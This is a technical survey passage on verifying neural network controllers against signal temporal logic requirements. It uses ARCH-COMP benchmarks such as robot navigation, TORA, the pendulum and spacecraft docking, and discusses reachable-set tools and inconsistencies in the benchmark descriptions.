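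But the sequence of advisories is not fixed. A pilot who pulls up harder in the first second arrives in a different state, where the network may issue a different advisory with a different set of permitted accelerations. That pilot could end up closer to the intruder than one who made the worst choice at every step. The published runs do not establish whether this can happen from −19.5, which depends on the nine networks. A complete check would have to follow each choice through the advisories it leads to. Over ten steps, there are at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of accelerations, each to be checked for the whole four-foot range of initial altitudes.

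## Robot navigation: a reach-avoid requirement checked on reachable sets

The navigation task in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks requires a robot to reach its destination without hitting anything, whereas the avoid requirements for aircraft do not specify where the aircraft end up. Checking that the robot arrives takes a different test from checking that it hits nothing.

### The task

Sasaki and colleagues model the robot as a point with position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $\nu$. The network reads all four variables and returns a turning rate $u_1$ and an acceleration $u_2$, both between −1 and 1:

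$$\dot x = \nu\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = \nu\sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = u_1, \qquad \dot\nu = u_2.$$

The control period is 0.2 seconds and a run lasts 6 seconds, so the network runs 30 times. The robot starts at rest with heading 0 and with $x$ and $y$ both between 2.9 and 3.1. The obstacle is the square $[1,2]\times[1,2]$, and the goal is the square $[-0.5,0.5]\times[-0.5,0.5]$. The robot must stay out of the obstacle for the whole 6 seconds and be in the goal at $t = 6$.

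The obstacle lies across the straight line from start to goal, and the robot initially faces away from the obstacle and the goal. At one radian per second, it needs about 2.4 seconds to turn towards the goal. It could also turn its rear towards the goal in 0.8 seconds and reverse, because the model allows negative speeds.

In signal temporal logic the requirement is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,6]}\,\neg(1\le x\le 2 \,\wedge\, 1\le y\le 2)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[6,6]}\,(-0.5\le x\le 0.5 \,\wedge\, -0.5\le y\le 0.5).$$

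The interval $[6,6]$ contains a single moment, so "eventually" and "always" mean the same thing there. This makes the formula stricter than the usual reach-avoid pattern with $\mathbf{F}_{[0,6]}$. A robot that enters the goal at 5 seconds and leaves before 6 satisfies the usual pattern but fails this one.

The requirement is lenient in other respects. It doesn't constrain the final speed, so the robot may cross the goal at full speed and leave it just after 6 seconds. It also treats the robot as a point. For a robot with a body, the engineer would have to enlarge the obstacle by the robot's radius.

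### Deciding it with reachable sets

Let $A$ be the set of states with a position in the obstacle and $G$ the set of states with a position in the goal. The requirement then becomes two conditions on reachable sets:

$$\mathcal{R}\bigl([0.2k,\;0.2(k+1)]\bigr)\cap A=\emptyset \quad\text{for } k=0,\dots,29, \qquad\qquad \mathcal{R}(6)\subseteq G.$$

The first condition covers whole time intervals, because a robot can clip a corner of the obstacle between two sampling instants, while the second concerns only one instant. With exact reachable sets, the two conditions together would be equivalent to the requirement.

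Tools compute enclosures of these sets one control period at a time. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, set out the alternation for their tool DiffReach. With the two checks for the navigation task added, it runs as follows:

1. Take the enclosure of the states at the start of the period and compute bounds on the network's output that are valid for every state in it.
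2. Hold the command constant and carry the states through the period in smaller time steps. Each small step gives an enclosure of all the states during that step, and the last one also gives an enclosure of the states at the end of the period.
3. Check that no enclosure from the small steps overlaps the obstacle.
4. Start the next period from the final enclosure. After the thirtieth period, check that the final enclosure lies inside the goal.

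A hand calculation shows that the first seven periods are safe whatever the network returns. The speed starts at zero and changes by at most 1 per second, so after $t$ seconds the robot is at most $t^2/2$ from where it started. The nearest starting point is 1.27 from the obstacle, and covering that distance takes at least 1.59 seconds. By 6 seconds the bound has grown to 18, which is too large to be useful, so checking the later periods requires information about the network.

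How tightly a tool can enclose the reachable states depends on how it passes this information from step 1 to step 2. In the earlier one-variable plant $x(k+1) = 1.5\,x(k) + N(x(k))$ with $N(x) = -x$, states in $[-1,1]$ produce network outputs in $[-1,1]$. A tool that keeps only these two intervals must allow for a state of 1 together with an output of 1, so it encloses the next states in $[-2.5, 2.5]$. The true range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Shen and Chou avoid much of this loss by bounding the output with linear functions of the state, which preserves information about which outputs go with which states.

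### What a passed or failed check proves

If the enclosure misses the obstacle, every trajectory misses it too, as with any avoid requirement. The goal check is sound for the same reason. The enclosure contains all the true states, and if either condition holds for a set, it holds for every subset. Checking only that the enclosure touches the goal would not be sound, because the part that touches it might contain no true state.

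A failed check does not prove that any trajectory violates the requirement. For example, the possible positions at some moment might form a line segment from $(0.8, 1.9)$ to $(1.1, 2.2)$. The segment passes just above the obstacle's corner at $(1, 2)$, since it is at $y = 2.1$ when $x = 1$. The smallest upright box around the segment includes the point $(1.05, 1.95)$, which is inside the obstacle. A tool that uses upright boxes therefore fails the check, although no trajectory hits the obstacle. The goal check can fail in the same way when a corner of a box sticks out of the goal.

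Splitting often helps. If the tool cuts the segment in half and puts a box around each half, the first box stays to the left of the obstacle and the second stays above it. Tools usually split the initial set instead and analyse each piece separately. The requirement holds if every piece passes, because every trajectory starts in some piece.

### One moment for all trajectories, or one for each

The navigation task specifies the exact time at which the robot must be in the goal. Most reach requirements give only a deadline, and then requiring each trajectory to be in the goal at some time differs from requiring all trajectories to be in the goal at the same time.

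Consider a discrete-time vehicle on a line that moves one unit to the left per step, $x(k+1) = x(k) - 1$, with goal $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and a deadline of three steps. Here are two of its trajectories:

| Start | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x(0)=2$ | 2 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| $x(0)=3$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | **0** |

Both meet the deadline, but they are never in the goal at the same step. For the initial set $[2,3]$, the exact reachable sets at steps 2 and 3 are $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$, and neither lies entirely in the goal. The containment check therefore fails at every step even though the requirement holds, and a more precise tool would not help because these sets are already exact. Splitting the initial set at 2.5 solves the problem, since the lower half is entirely in the goal at step 2 and the upper half at step 3.

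*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions. The forward version requires each initial state to have a step, which may differ between initial states, at which all the states reachable from it are in the goal. The backward version computes the set of states that must be in the goal after a given number of steps, whatever the disturbance, and requires this set to contain the whole initial set for some number of steps. All trajectories are then in the goal at the same step, so the backward version implies the forward one. The vehicle above satisfies only the forward version.

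With disturbances, even the forward version is stricter than $\mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,\text{goal}$, because it requires two trajectories from the same initial state to be in the goal at the same step, while the formula allows them to arrive at different steps.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines some forward steps from the initial set with some backward steps from the goal. It proves that the system reaches the goal if the forward set lies inside the backward set where they meet. The forward set must be an over-approximation, as before, but the backward set must be an under-approximation, because a set that is too large would include states from which the system misses the goal.

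### TORA and the unicycle

TORA, another ARCH-COMP benchmark, has a goal that trajectories can only pass through. A cart hangs on a spring, and a rotating arm inside the cart pushes it around. With cart position $x_1$, cart velocity $x_2$, arm angle $x_3$ and arm velocity $x_4$, the equations are

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1\sin x_3, \qquad \dot x_3 = x_4, \qquad \dot x_4 = u.$$

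The cart starts with $x_1 \in [-0.77,-0.75]$ and $x_2 \in [-0.45,-0.43]$. Within 5 seconds it must reach the goal, $x_1 \in [-0.1, 0.2]$ and $x_2 \in [-0.9,-0.6]$. Inside the goal, the position $x_1$ falls by at least 0.6 per second. The goal is 0.3 wide in $x_1$, so no trajectory can stay there for more than half a second. A check that the whole reachable set lies inside the goal at a single moment can therefore succeed only if all trajectories cross the goal at nearly the same time.

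The initial set is small, and all four tools in the 2026 comparison proved the requirement for both controllers the benchmark supplies for it (immrax used continuous feedback, as it always does). JuliaReach took between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds per controller and did not split the initial set. A third TORA controller has a remain requirement instead, under which all four variables must stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. JuliaReach split the initial set into 240 boxes for that controller and took 66 seconds.

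The unicycle, the small car from the first section, moves like the navigation robot, except for the error $w$ of at most $10^{-4}$ in its acceleration. It starts near $(9.5, -4.5)$ and must enter a box around the origin within 10 seconds, with its heading and speed also close to zero. The formula for this requirement is $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{goal}$.

According to Sasaki and colleagues, simulated trajectories reach the box only at the last moment. JuliaReach therefore evaluated its enclosure at exactly $t = 10$ and showed that it lies in the goal. This proves $\mathbf{F}_{[10,10]}\,\text{goal}$, which is stronger than the requirement. There was no need to check the enclosure for the whole last time step, which would have been harder because that enclosure also contains states from just before arrival. The proof took 7 seconds with 21 pieces. CORA and CROWN-Reach also verified the unicycle,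 in 8 and 11 seconds.

JuliaReach treated $w$ as an unknown constant, so its proof covers only errors that keep one value for the whole run. "Bounded error" is usually read to include errors that vary over time. The proof doesn't cover those, though an error this small is unlikely to change the verdict.

### A controller trained to be verified

The navigation benchmark comes with two networks of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from individual states, produced the "standard" controller. For the "robust" one, the training procedure represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights from the whole set. The 2026 results are:

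| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Verified in 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | Verified in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified in 134.9 s, with 640 pieces | Verified in 22.5 s, with 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Could not verify | Verified in 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | Verified in 32.6 s, with 225 pieces |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each proved that both controllers satisfy the requirement, but the standard controller was harder to verify. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting square into pieces of 0.005 by 0.0125 for the standard controller, while pieces of 0.04 by 0.04 were enough for the robust one. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller. JuliaReach's check failed on the standard controller even though the system meets the requirement, so a failed check does not show that a system violates its requirement.

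This result comes from one pair of networks on one task, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The direction is plausible, though, and Shen and Chou found the same on other tasks. They added a term to the training loss that penalises large computed reachable sets. In experiments with pushing an object and flying a quadrotor, this gave much tighter reachable sets but slightly worse prediction or tracking. The computed sets also came closer to the spread of simulated trajectories, so they did not shrink only because the trajectories bunched together.

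The ARCH-COMP results give verdicts and times, so they would not show a loss of driving performance. The formula would not show it either, because a controller that steers the robot clumsily around the obstacle still satisfies the formula as long as the robot is in the goal at 6 seconds.

### The same benchmarks in discrete time

An STL formula leaves the plant, the network and the initial set to be specified elsewhere. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, put everything into one definition. It describes a neural feedback system as a tuple with eleven components. There are $n$ state variables and $m$ controller outputs. $\mathbf{I}$ is the initial set, $\mathbf{F}$ gives the plant's motion without control, $\mathbf{E}$ contains the possible disturbances, $\mathbf{u}$ is the network, and the matrix $B$ determines which state variables the commands act on. The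 system runs for $T$ steps of length $\delta$. $\mathbf{G}$ is the goal, and $\mathbf{A}(t)$ is the unsafe set at step $t$. The next states are those of a forward Euler step,

$$\mathit{next}(\mathbf{x}) = \{\,\mathbf{x} + (\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{x}) + B\,\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon\in\mathbf{E}\,\}.$$

Write $\tau(\mathbf{X})_t$ for the set of states reachable from $\mathbf{X}$ after $t$ steps. The system is safe if

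$$\forall \mathbf{x}\in\mathbf{I}\;\;\exists t\in\{0,\dots,T\}:\ \tau(\{\mathbf{x}\})_t\subseteq\mathbf{G} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall t\in\{0,\dots,T\}:\ \tau(\mathbf{I})_t\cap\mathbf{A}(t)=\emptyset.$$

The reach condition allows each initial state to reach the goal at a different step. Akinwande and colleagues apply a stronger test to the computed sets, which requires the whole enclosure to lie in the goal at a single step $t^*$. When their algorithm splits a set of states, it tests each piece separately.

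The definition can express more than plain reach-avoid because the unsafe set may change from step to step. For example, it can express the pendulum's delayed remain requirement by making all angles outside $[0,1]$ unsafe from step 10 to step 20 and nothing unsafe before that. But the goal is the same at every step, which changes the navigation task. The original requires the robot to be in the goal at 6 seconds, while in the paper's version it may be there at any step from 0 to 30. The definition could also express the original requirement, by making every state outside the goal unsafe at step 30. For the quadrotor benchmark, the tuple requires the drone to bring its altitude into a narrow band but drops the original requirement to keep it there.

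The Euler step can change the verdict too. Akinwande and colleagues mark four of their twelve instances as having requirements that don't hold, including both TORA reach instances, which all four tools had proved for the continuous plant. A short calculation explains the reversal. With $\delta = 0.5$, the cart's update is

$$x_1(k+1) = x_1(k) + 0.5\,x_2(k), \qquad x_2(k+1) = x_2(k) - 0.5\,x_1(k) + 0.05\sin x_3(k).$$

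No controller can meet the requirement in the Euler version. Without the sine term, each step multiplies $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ by 1.25, so the distance of $(x_1,x_2)$ from the origin grows by about 12 percent, whereas for a real spring it would stay constant. The sine term can reduce the distance by at most 0.05 per step. The cart starts at a distance of at least 0.86, so the distance exceeds 0.97 by step 2 and keeps growing. Every point of the goal is within 0.93 of the origin, so the cart is outside the goal from step 2 on. It is not in the goal at steps 0 and 1 either, because $x_1$ is still below −0.7.

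The single pendulum is also among the four. For the same network and formula, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement with sample-and-hold, immrax found a violation with continuous feedback, and the Euler version also fails.

The experiment compares a new algorithm, CLIPPER, with five existing tools on twelve instances from nine ARCH-COMP benchmarks. CLIPPER writes out all the steps of the loop as one large computation, bounds it with linear functions, and splits sets of states where the bounds are too loose. By the paper's count, CLIPPER solved ten instances and CORA eight, but these totals include instances whose requirement is false, where "solving" means only computing the reachable sets. Of the eight instances whose requirement holds, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. OvertPoly, OVERTVerify and immrax certified three each, and CROWN-Reach certified one. No tool certified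 the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking benchmark.

CROWN-Reach's low count is weak evidence of how it performs on the original benchmarks. It has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code. It had also proved both navigation instances in continuous time.

On the discrete navigation task, only CLIPPER and CORA succeeded, and the robust controller again took much less time to verify. CLIPPER needed 865 seconds for the standard controller and 106 for the robust one, while CORA needed 265 and 7. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA is faster here because its shapes can rotate with the set of possible states as the robot turns, while CLIPPER's axis-aligned boxes have to grow to cover the rotated set's corners.

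## The ARCH-COMP benchmark files: equations, a network and plain text

The navigation task, TORA, the unicycle and VerticalCAS are four of the twelve benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The category for neural network control systems began in 2019, and 2026 was its eighth edition. (The abstract of *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) also calls 2024 the eighth, but by the organisers' later numbering it was the sixth.)

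The organisers do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues want to show what current tools can do, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks may favour some tools over others. The groups choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join, and all tools run on the same server. The four tools that took part in 2026 were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* by Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) also includes NNV from Vanderbilt University, which did not take part in 2026.

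The organisers have called the category complementary to VNN-COMP since at least the report by Johnson (2021). VNN-COMP covers open-loop specifications of networks, and ARCH-COMP covers the closed loop. VNN-COMP's files use VNN-LIB and ONNX, so a program can read both the requirement and the network, whereas in ARCH-COMP a person has to read the requirement and program it.

### What a benchmark consists of

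The organisers share each plant as plain code, such as a MATLAB function, and each group copies the differential equations into its own tool. They supply the network in ONNX, in MATLAB's .mat format and in the format its proposer used, although two of the three TORA controllers have no ONNX version. They describe the requirement in a plain text file. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

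The network file does not always contain the whole controller. For one TORA controller, the torque is the network's output minus 10, and for the other two it is 11 times the output. The unicycle's commands are the network's outputs minus 20. These conversions appear only in the text, so a VNN-LIB query about the first TORA network would have to specify an output of 10 to describe zero torque. The docking benchmark avoids this problem by including the conversions in its network file as extra linear layers.

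The table sorts the suite by type of requirement. The last column divides the horizon by the control period.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Time window | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Avoid: never closer than the safe distance | 0 to 5 s | 50 |
| VerticalCAS | Avoid | Steps 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Attitude control | Avoid | 0 to 3 s | 30 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | Remain | 0 to 20 s | 20 |
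| Single pendulum | Remain, delayed start | 0.5 to 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Remain | 0 to 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Remain | 0 to 0.4 s | 20 |
| Airplane | Remain | 0 to 2 s | 20 |
| Spacecraft docking | Remain, nonlinear constraint | 0 to 40 s | 40 |
| CartPole | Remain, delayed start | 8 to 10 s | 500 |
| TORA, other two controllers | Reach | By 5 s | 10 |
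| Unicycle | Reach | By 10 s | 50 |
| Navigation | Reach-avoid | Goal at exactly 6 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor | Reach-and-stay | 5 s, no settling time | 50 |

Every requirement has a time limit, so no benchmark requires an invariant set. CartPole's network runs every 0.02 seconds, which gives ten times as many executions over the whole run as in any other benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequency makes the computed sets too loose for most tools.

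### Seconds or control periods

An early version of the single pendulum's text got the window from 0.5 to 1 second wrong, and the verdict changed with it.

The correction came in *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, a thread that the user ttj started on the competition's forum. Another user, schillic, had simulated the pendulum and found that it seemed to meet its requirement, which contradicted NNV's published result. A third user, manzand, traced the disagreement to the text in the repository, which gave a window of 10 to 20 seconds when the proposers had meant control periods 10 to 20. With the corrected window, schillic's simulations also violated the requirement.

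In the same thread, schillic could not explain a third state variable in NNV's model, which increased at a rate of 20 per second. It was a clock that counted control periods for the plots and had no effect on the pendulum. Someone reading only the code has to work out which equations describe the plant and which are bookkeeping.

The current benchmark starts the pendulum at angles up to 1.175 radians, which is close to the limit. JuliaReach proves the requirement for this initial set, but its *Inverted Pendulum* also shows that when the same pendulum starts at 1.2 radians, falling at 0.2 radians per second, it is still outside the permitted range at half a second.

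### The same pendulum in three loops

Because the margin is so narrow, small changes to the loop can also change the verdict. The requirement holds with sample-and-hold but fails with continuous feedback and in the Euler version. In immrax's simulation with continuous feedback, a beam that starts from the upper corner of the initial set comes into range too late.

A likely explanation is that the controller pushes less as the beam nears upright. Sample-and-hold keeps the stronger push from the start of each period until its end, so the beam approaches slightly faster.

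The benchmark text says that the requirement applies "analogously" in discrete time. A constant acceleration $a$ shows why the Euler version can fail even so. After half a second, a real beam has moved $0.5^2 a/2 = 0.125\,a$ because of the acceleration. In the Euler version each angle update uses the old velocity, and ten steps of 0.05 seconds give

$$0.05^2\,(9+8+\dots+1+0)\,a = 0.1125\,a.$$

Without any acceleration, the beam would drift from the upper corner to $1.175 + 0.5\cdot 0.2 = 1.275$ radians in half a second. A constant acceleration of −2.2 brings the real beam back to 1 radian in that time, but the Euler beam only to 1.0275. The actual acceleration varies, but for the same sequence of accelerations, the Euler angle is too high whenever the beam ends up moving inwards.

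### Attitude control: two contradictory sentences and two contradictory results

According to the attitude control text, the rotating body should not reach an unsafe box within 3 seconds. The next sentence gives the aim as showing that this specification does not hold, which would require a trajectory that enters the box. But CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved that no trajectory does. JuliaReach's *Attitude Control* encodes the requirement as a check that the computed sets do not intersect the unsafe box.

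The second sentence makes sense if "specification" there means reaching the unsafe set. It may also be left over from an earlier version of the benchmark. Either way, someone programming the benchmark from the text could test the opposite of what the other groups test.

immrax's result is harder to interpret. The table marks the benchmark as falsified, while the accompanying text says that immrax verified it. Sasaki and colleagues list attitude control among the benchmarks where continuous feedback can lead to a different outcome, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had reported such a disparity the year before. Both passages support the table. The initial state of a violating trajectory would settle the matter, since anyone could simulate it, but the report gives none.

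### Double pendulum and airplane: the text and the code differ

The double pendulum has two controllers, named "less robust" and "more robust". The "less robust" controller must keep both angles and both angular velocities in $[-1.7, 2]$ for 1 second, and CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does. The "more robust" controller has a shorter control period and must keep them in $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for 0.4 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found a violation of this requirement. Because the requirements and control periods differ, the results don't show which controller would do better on the same task.

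JuliaReach's *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum*, the tool's documentation page for this benchmark, uses different boxes again, $[-1, 1.7]$ and $[-0.5, 1.5]$, which both lie inside the boxes in the competition text. A proof for the smaller boxes also holds for the larger ones, but a trajectory that leaves a smaller box may still be inside the larger one.

The airplane benchmark has a similar mismatch. The competition text allows a sideways position between −1 and 1, while JuliaReach's *Airplane* allows only −0.5 to 0.5. The documentation page shows a violation in the fourth control period, and JuliaReach's 2026 run found one within seven periods, as one would expect from a wider bound. The airplane violates both bounds here, but one that drifted to 0.7 and came back would violate only the narrower bound.

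On the same page, the printed plant equation for the pitch angle $\theta$ multiplies the pitch rate by $\cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the roll angle, but the code multiplies it by $\cos\theta$. The run that violates the requirement starts with both angles equal to 1, so the error has no effect at first. CORA and CROWN-Reach also found violations, so the verdict probably doesn't depend on this error. Such errors are hard to avoid when every group types in the twelve differential equations separately.

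### Quadrotor: staying without a settling time

The quadrotor starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4. It must stabilise its altitude in the band from 0.94 to 1.06 and remain there, with a horizon of 5 seconds. The text doesn't say when it has to arrive. Taken literally, the requirement is

$$\exists s\in[0,5]\;\;\forall t\in[s,5]:\; 0.94\le x_3(t)\le 1.06.$$

A drone that enters the band at exactly 5 seconds satisfies the formula with $s=5$. The formula therefore requires only that the drone be in the band at the end of the run, and the word "remain" adds no further requirement. JuliaReach checks only the last computed set. To require the drone to stay in the band, the text would have to specify a settling time. With a settling time of 4 seconds, for example, the formula would be $\mathbf{G}_{[4,5]}(0.94\le x_3\le 1.06)$.

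CORA verified the benchmark in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and used 1,024 pieces. Sasaki and colleagues do not say which points in time those two proofs cover. JuliaReach succeeded only on an initial set with 1 percent of the original width in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume, so the results table lists its result on the original benchmark as unknown.

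Two mistakes in the benchmark descriptions could mislead a newcomer. Both the competition text and JuliaReach's page define $x_3$ as the altitude but also call it the "attitude", which in aviation means orientation. JuliaReach's page also gives the horizon as 50 time units, but the code uses 5 time units, divided into 50 control periods.

### CartPole: a check mark for a smaller initial set

CartPole has a settling time of 8 seconds, after which the cart and pole must stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA's results table gives it a check mark with an asterisk. The proof covers only an initial set with 40 percent of the original width in each of the four dimensions, which is 2.6 percent of the original volume. CROWN-Reach lists the result for "Balancing", presumably the same benchmark, as unknown.

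The text also leaves other points open. It gives the cart's position as a number between −0.5 and 0.5, which suggests a rail of that length, but the formula does not constrain the position before second 8. A cart that travelled to 0.7 and returned in time would satisfy the formula, although a real one would hit the end of the rail. The text also gives the controller a "latency" of 0.02 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues probably mean the control period, since they refer elsewhere to the high frequency of the control steps, but the word could also mean a delay between reading the state and acting on it, which would be a different loop.

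The text is also inconsistent about the pole's moment of inertia. It defines it as $\tfrac34 m l^2$, which comes to 0.0101 for the given mass and length, but lists it as 0.0105. This 4 percent difference may not matter for a robust controller, but the requirement here allows deviations of only a thousandth.

### Docking: is the nonlinear constraint the obstacle?

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another at relative position $(s_x, s_y)$. Its speed must satisfy

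$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2+\dot s_y^2}\;\le\;0.2+2n\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}, \qquad n=0.001027,$$

for 40 seconds. No tool has proved this for the full initial set, and Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear constraint, the only one in the suite.

The initial set may be a bigger obstacle. It allows positions from 70 to 106 and velocities from −0.28 to 0.28 in each direction. At $s_x=s_y=70$ the speed limit is 0.403, and a spacecraft moving at 0.28 in both directions has a speed of 0.396, so the worst initial state is only 0.007 below the limit. The check fails if the enclosure grows by just over 0.005 in both velocities near that corner.

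JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* puts a box around each computed set and compares the highest speed with the lowest speed limit in the box. The speed depends only on the velocities and the limit only on the positions, so this comparison is exact for the box, apart from rounding, and the nonlinearity adds no error beyond that of using a box. With initial velocities of at most 0.14, the highest starting speed is 0.198, less than half the limit, and JuliaReach proves the requirement in about 2 seconds on that page.

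A tool that accepts only linear inequalities could use a slightly stricter requirement. Let $L = 0.2+2n(s_x+s_y)/\sqrt2$, which is never larger than the true speed limit. The two conditions

$$|\dot s_x|+(\sqrt2-1)|\dot s_y|\le L, \qquad (\sqrt2-1)|\dot s_x|+|\dot s_y|\le L$$

keep the velocity inside an octagon that fits in the circle of radius $L$, so together they imply the original constraint. Without the absolute values they become eight linear inequalities. At the worst initial state they leave the same margin as the original. Proving them would prove the benchmark, but a trajectory that violates them might still obey the original speed limit. They also would not stop the reachable set from growing, which is the reason CORA gives for its own failure.

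The constraint printed on JuliaReach's page also contains a copying error. It has norm signs around the sums of squares, where the code has square roots. As printed, the constraint compares the squared speed with a limit of more than 20 near the start, so hardly any motion would violate it.

### How the tools encode a requirement

In JuliaReach, the pendulum formula $\mathbf{G}_{[0.5,1]}(0\le\theta\le1)$ is spread over several parts of the code. The length of the run sets the upper end of the time window. The lower end is in a predicate, a function that checks the computed sets and skips those that end at or before 0.5 seconds. The initial set is in the plant definition. Extending the run to 2 seconds for a longer plot would also change the requirement.

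There are also separate predicates for proving and refuting it, because the computed sets are over-approximations:

```
to prove:   every computed set that ends after 0.5 s
            has a bounding box with no unsafe state in it
to refute:  some computed set between 0.5 s and 1 s
            has a bounding box made up of unsafe states only
```

If a box contains both safe and unsafe states, neither test succeeds. To refute the requirement, JuliaReach starts from a single initial state and keeps the run short.

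For TORA, as for the unicycle, the predicate is stricter than the requirement. According to JuliaReach's *Translational Oscillations by a Rotational Actuator (TORA)*, the tool checks the goal at the end of the run, so if the check fails, the cart may still have passed through the goal earlier.

NNV takes more of the control loop as named settings. NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems* lists the initial set, the reference input, the control period, the integration step and a map from plant outputs to network inputs. The horizon is a number of control steps. In the cruise control example in NNV's *Control Systems*, 50 steps make 5 seconds. A loop in the script then checks every reachable set against half-spaces (linear inequalities), which amounts to "always" for a linear condition. Checking "eventually" would need a different script loop, and the docking constraint would need a linear substitute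 such as the octagon.

JuliaReach's predicates can be any function, which makes them more flexible but also means that no other tool can read them. VerticalCAS did not fit CORA or JuliaReach because it has discrete time and nine networks, so both groups wrote a custom algorithm for it.

### The older route: hybrid automata

A common format for closed loops existed before these tool-specific scripts. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and jumps between modes that can reset variables. The pendulum needs only one mode, in which the beam follows its equation of motion, the torque stays constant and a clock runs. When the clock reaches 0.05, a jump resets it to zero and sets the torque to $N(\theta,\dot\theta)$. With a second clock for total time, the requirement can be written as a set of unsafe states, namely those with total time between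 0.5 and 1 and $\theta$ outside $[0,1]$.

This description makes the sample-and-hold explicit, which the benchmark text does not always do. Tools can also exchange such models. Since its 2018 release, CORA has been able to import automata from SpaceEx, another tool, and NNV has worked with CORA and HyST, a converter for hybrid automata.

The difficulty is the reset $u := N(\theta,\dot\theta)$, which contains a neural network. The pendulum controller has 50 ReLU units, and each can be on or off. Giving each combination its own mode would require up to $2^{50}$ modes, about a quadrillion, although most combinations would never occur.

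Verisig, a participant in earlier editions, turns the network itself into an automaton. This works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a neuron's input is $z$, and let $g(t)=\sigma(tz)$. Then

$$\dot g = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0)=\tfrac12, \qquad g(1)=\sigma(z).$$

If a variable starts at one half and follows this differential equation for one unit of artificial time, it ends at the neuron's output. Each layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons evolve together while the plant's state stays fixed. This produces an ordinary hybrid automaton that existing reachability tools can analyse. A ReLU has a kink at zero and doesn't satisfy a smooth equation of this kind, so the pendulum controller would need a different treatment. After the translation, the model no longer uses the ONNX file.

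### A file for the whole loop

Sasaki and colleagues propose a standard like VNN-LIB for closed loops, which would state the initial set and the type of property, such as safety, reach or avoid. They also propose a single file that would describe the feedback connection and the control period as well, so that tools could run benchmarks automatically.

JuliaReach already has a data type, the "controlled plant", that covers much of the second proposal. According to the documentation on JuliaHub, it contains the plant with its initial set, the controller, the roles of the variables, the control period, and the pre- and postprocessing of the network's inputs and outputs. It has no field for the requirement. The table adds that field and others for the details that caused trouble, and fills them in for the single pendulum.

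| Field | Entry for the single pendulum | Doubt that the field would remove |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | $\theta$ in radians from upright, $\dot\theta$ in radians per second | Quadrotor: altitude or attitude |
| Plant | $\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8u$ | Airplane: $\cos\phi$ or $\cos\theta$ |
| Disturbance | None | Unicycle: constant or varying error |
| Network | File name, inputs $(\theta,\dot\theta)$, output $u$ | Order of inputs and outputs |
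| Pre- and postprocessing | None | TORA: subtract 10 from the output |
| Feedback | Sample-and-hold, period 0.05 s, no delay | immrax: continuous feedback; CartPole: latency |
| Time | Continuous | Euler version fails |
| Initial set | $\theta\in[1, 1.175]$, $\dot\theta\in[0, 0.2]$ | CartPole: proof for a smaller set |
| Requirement | For every initial state: $\mathbf{G}_{[0.5,1]}(0\le\theta\le1)$, time in seconds | Seconds or control periods; quadrotor without a settling time |

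The first proposal alone would not have explained the disagreement over the pendulum, because immrax and the other tools used the same initial set and property and differed only in the feedback. The file also needs to give the requirement as a formula, with its time window and units. A label such as "reach" would not be enough, because the results tables already use it for the pendulum, the quadrotor and CartPole, which are all supposed to stay within a given region.

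With a unified file, a team that had to change a field for its tool could publish the changed file with its result, so readers would see which system and initial states the check mark refers to. The unified file would not enable immrax to analyse sample-and-hold, or JuliaReach to handle the quadrotor's full initial set.

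## Magnetic levitation: an STL requirement tested by searching for violations

ARCH-COMP also has a falsification category, which has published results since 2017. Each benchmark consists of an executable model, a range of input signals and a temporal logic formula, so participants don't have to retype a plant's equations from a text file. Most of the models are in Simulink, MathWorks' software for simulating systems drawn as block diagrams. Each tool searches for an input signal that makes the model's output violate the formula. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019) note in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* that many methods observe only a model's inputs and outputs, because Simulink models are complex and have unclear semantics.

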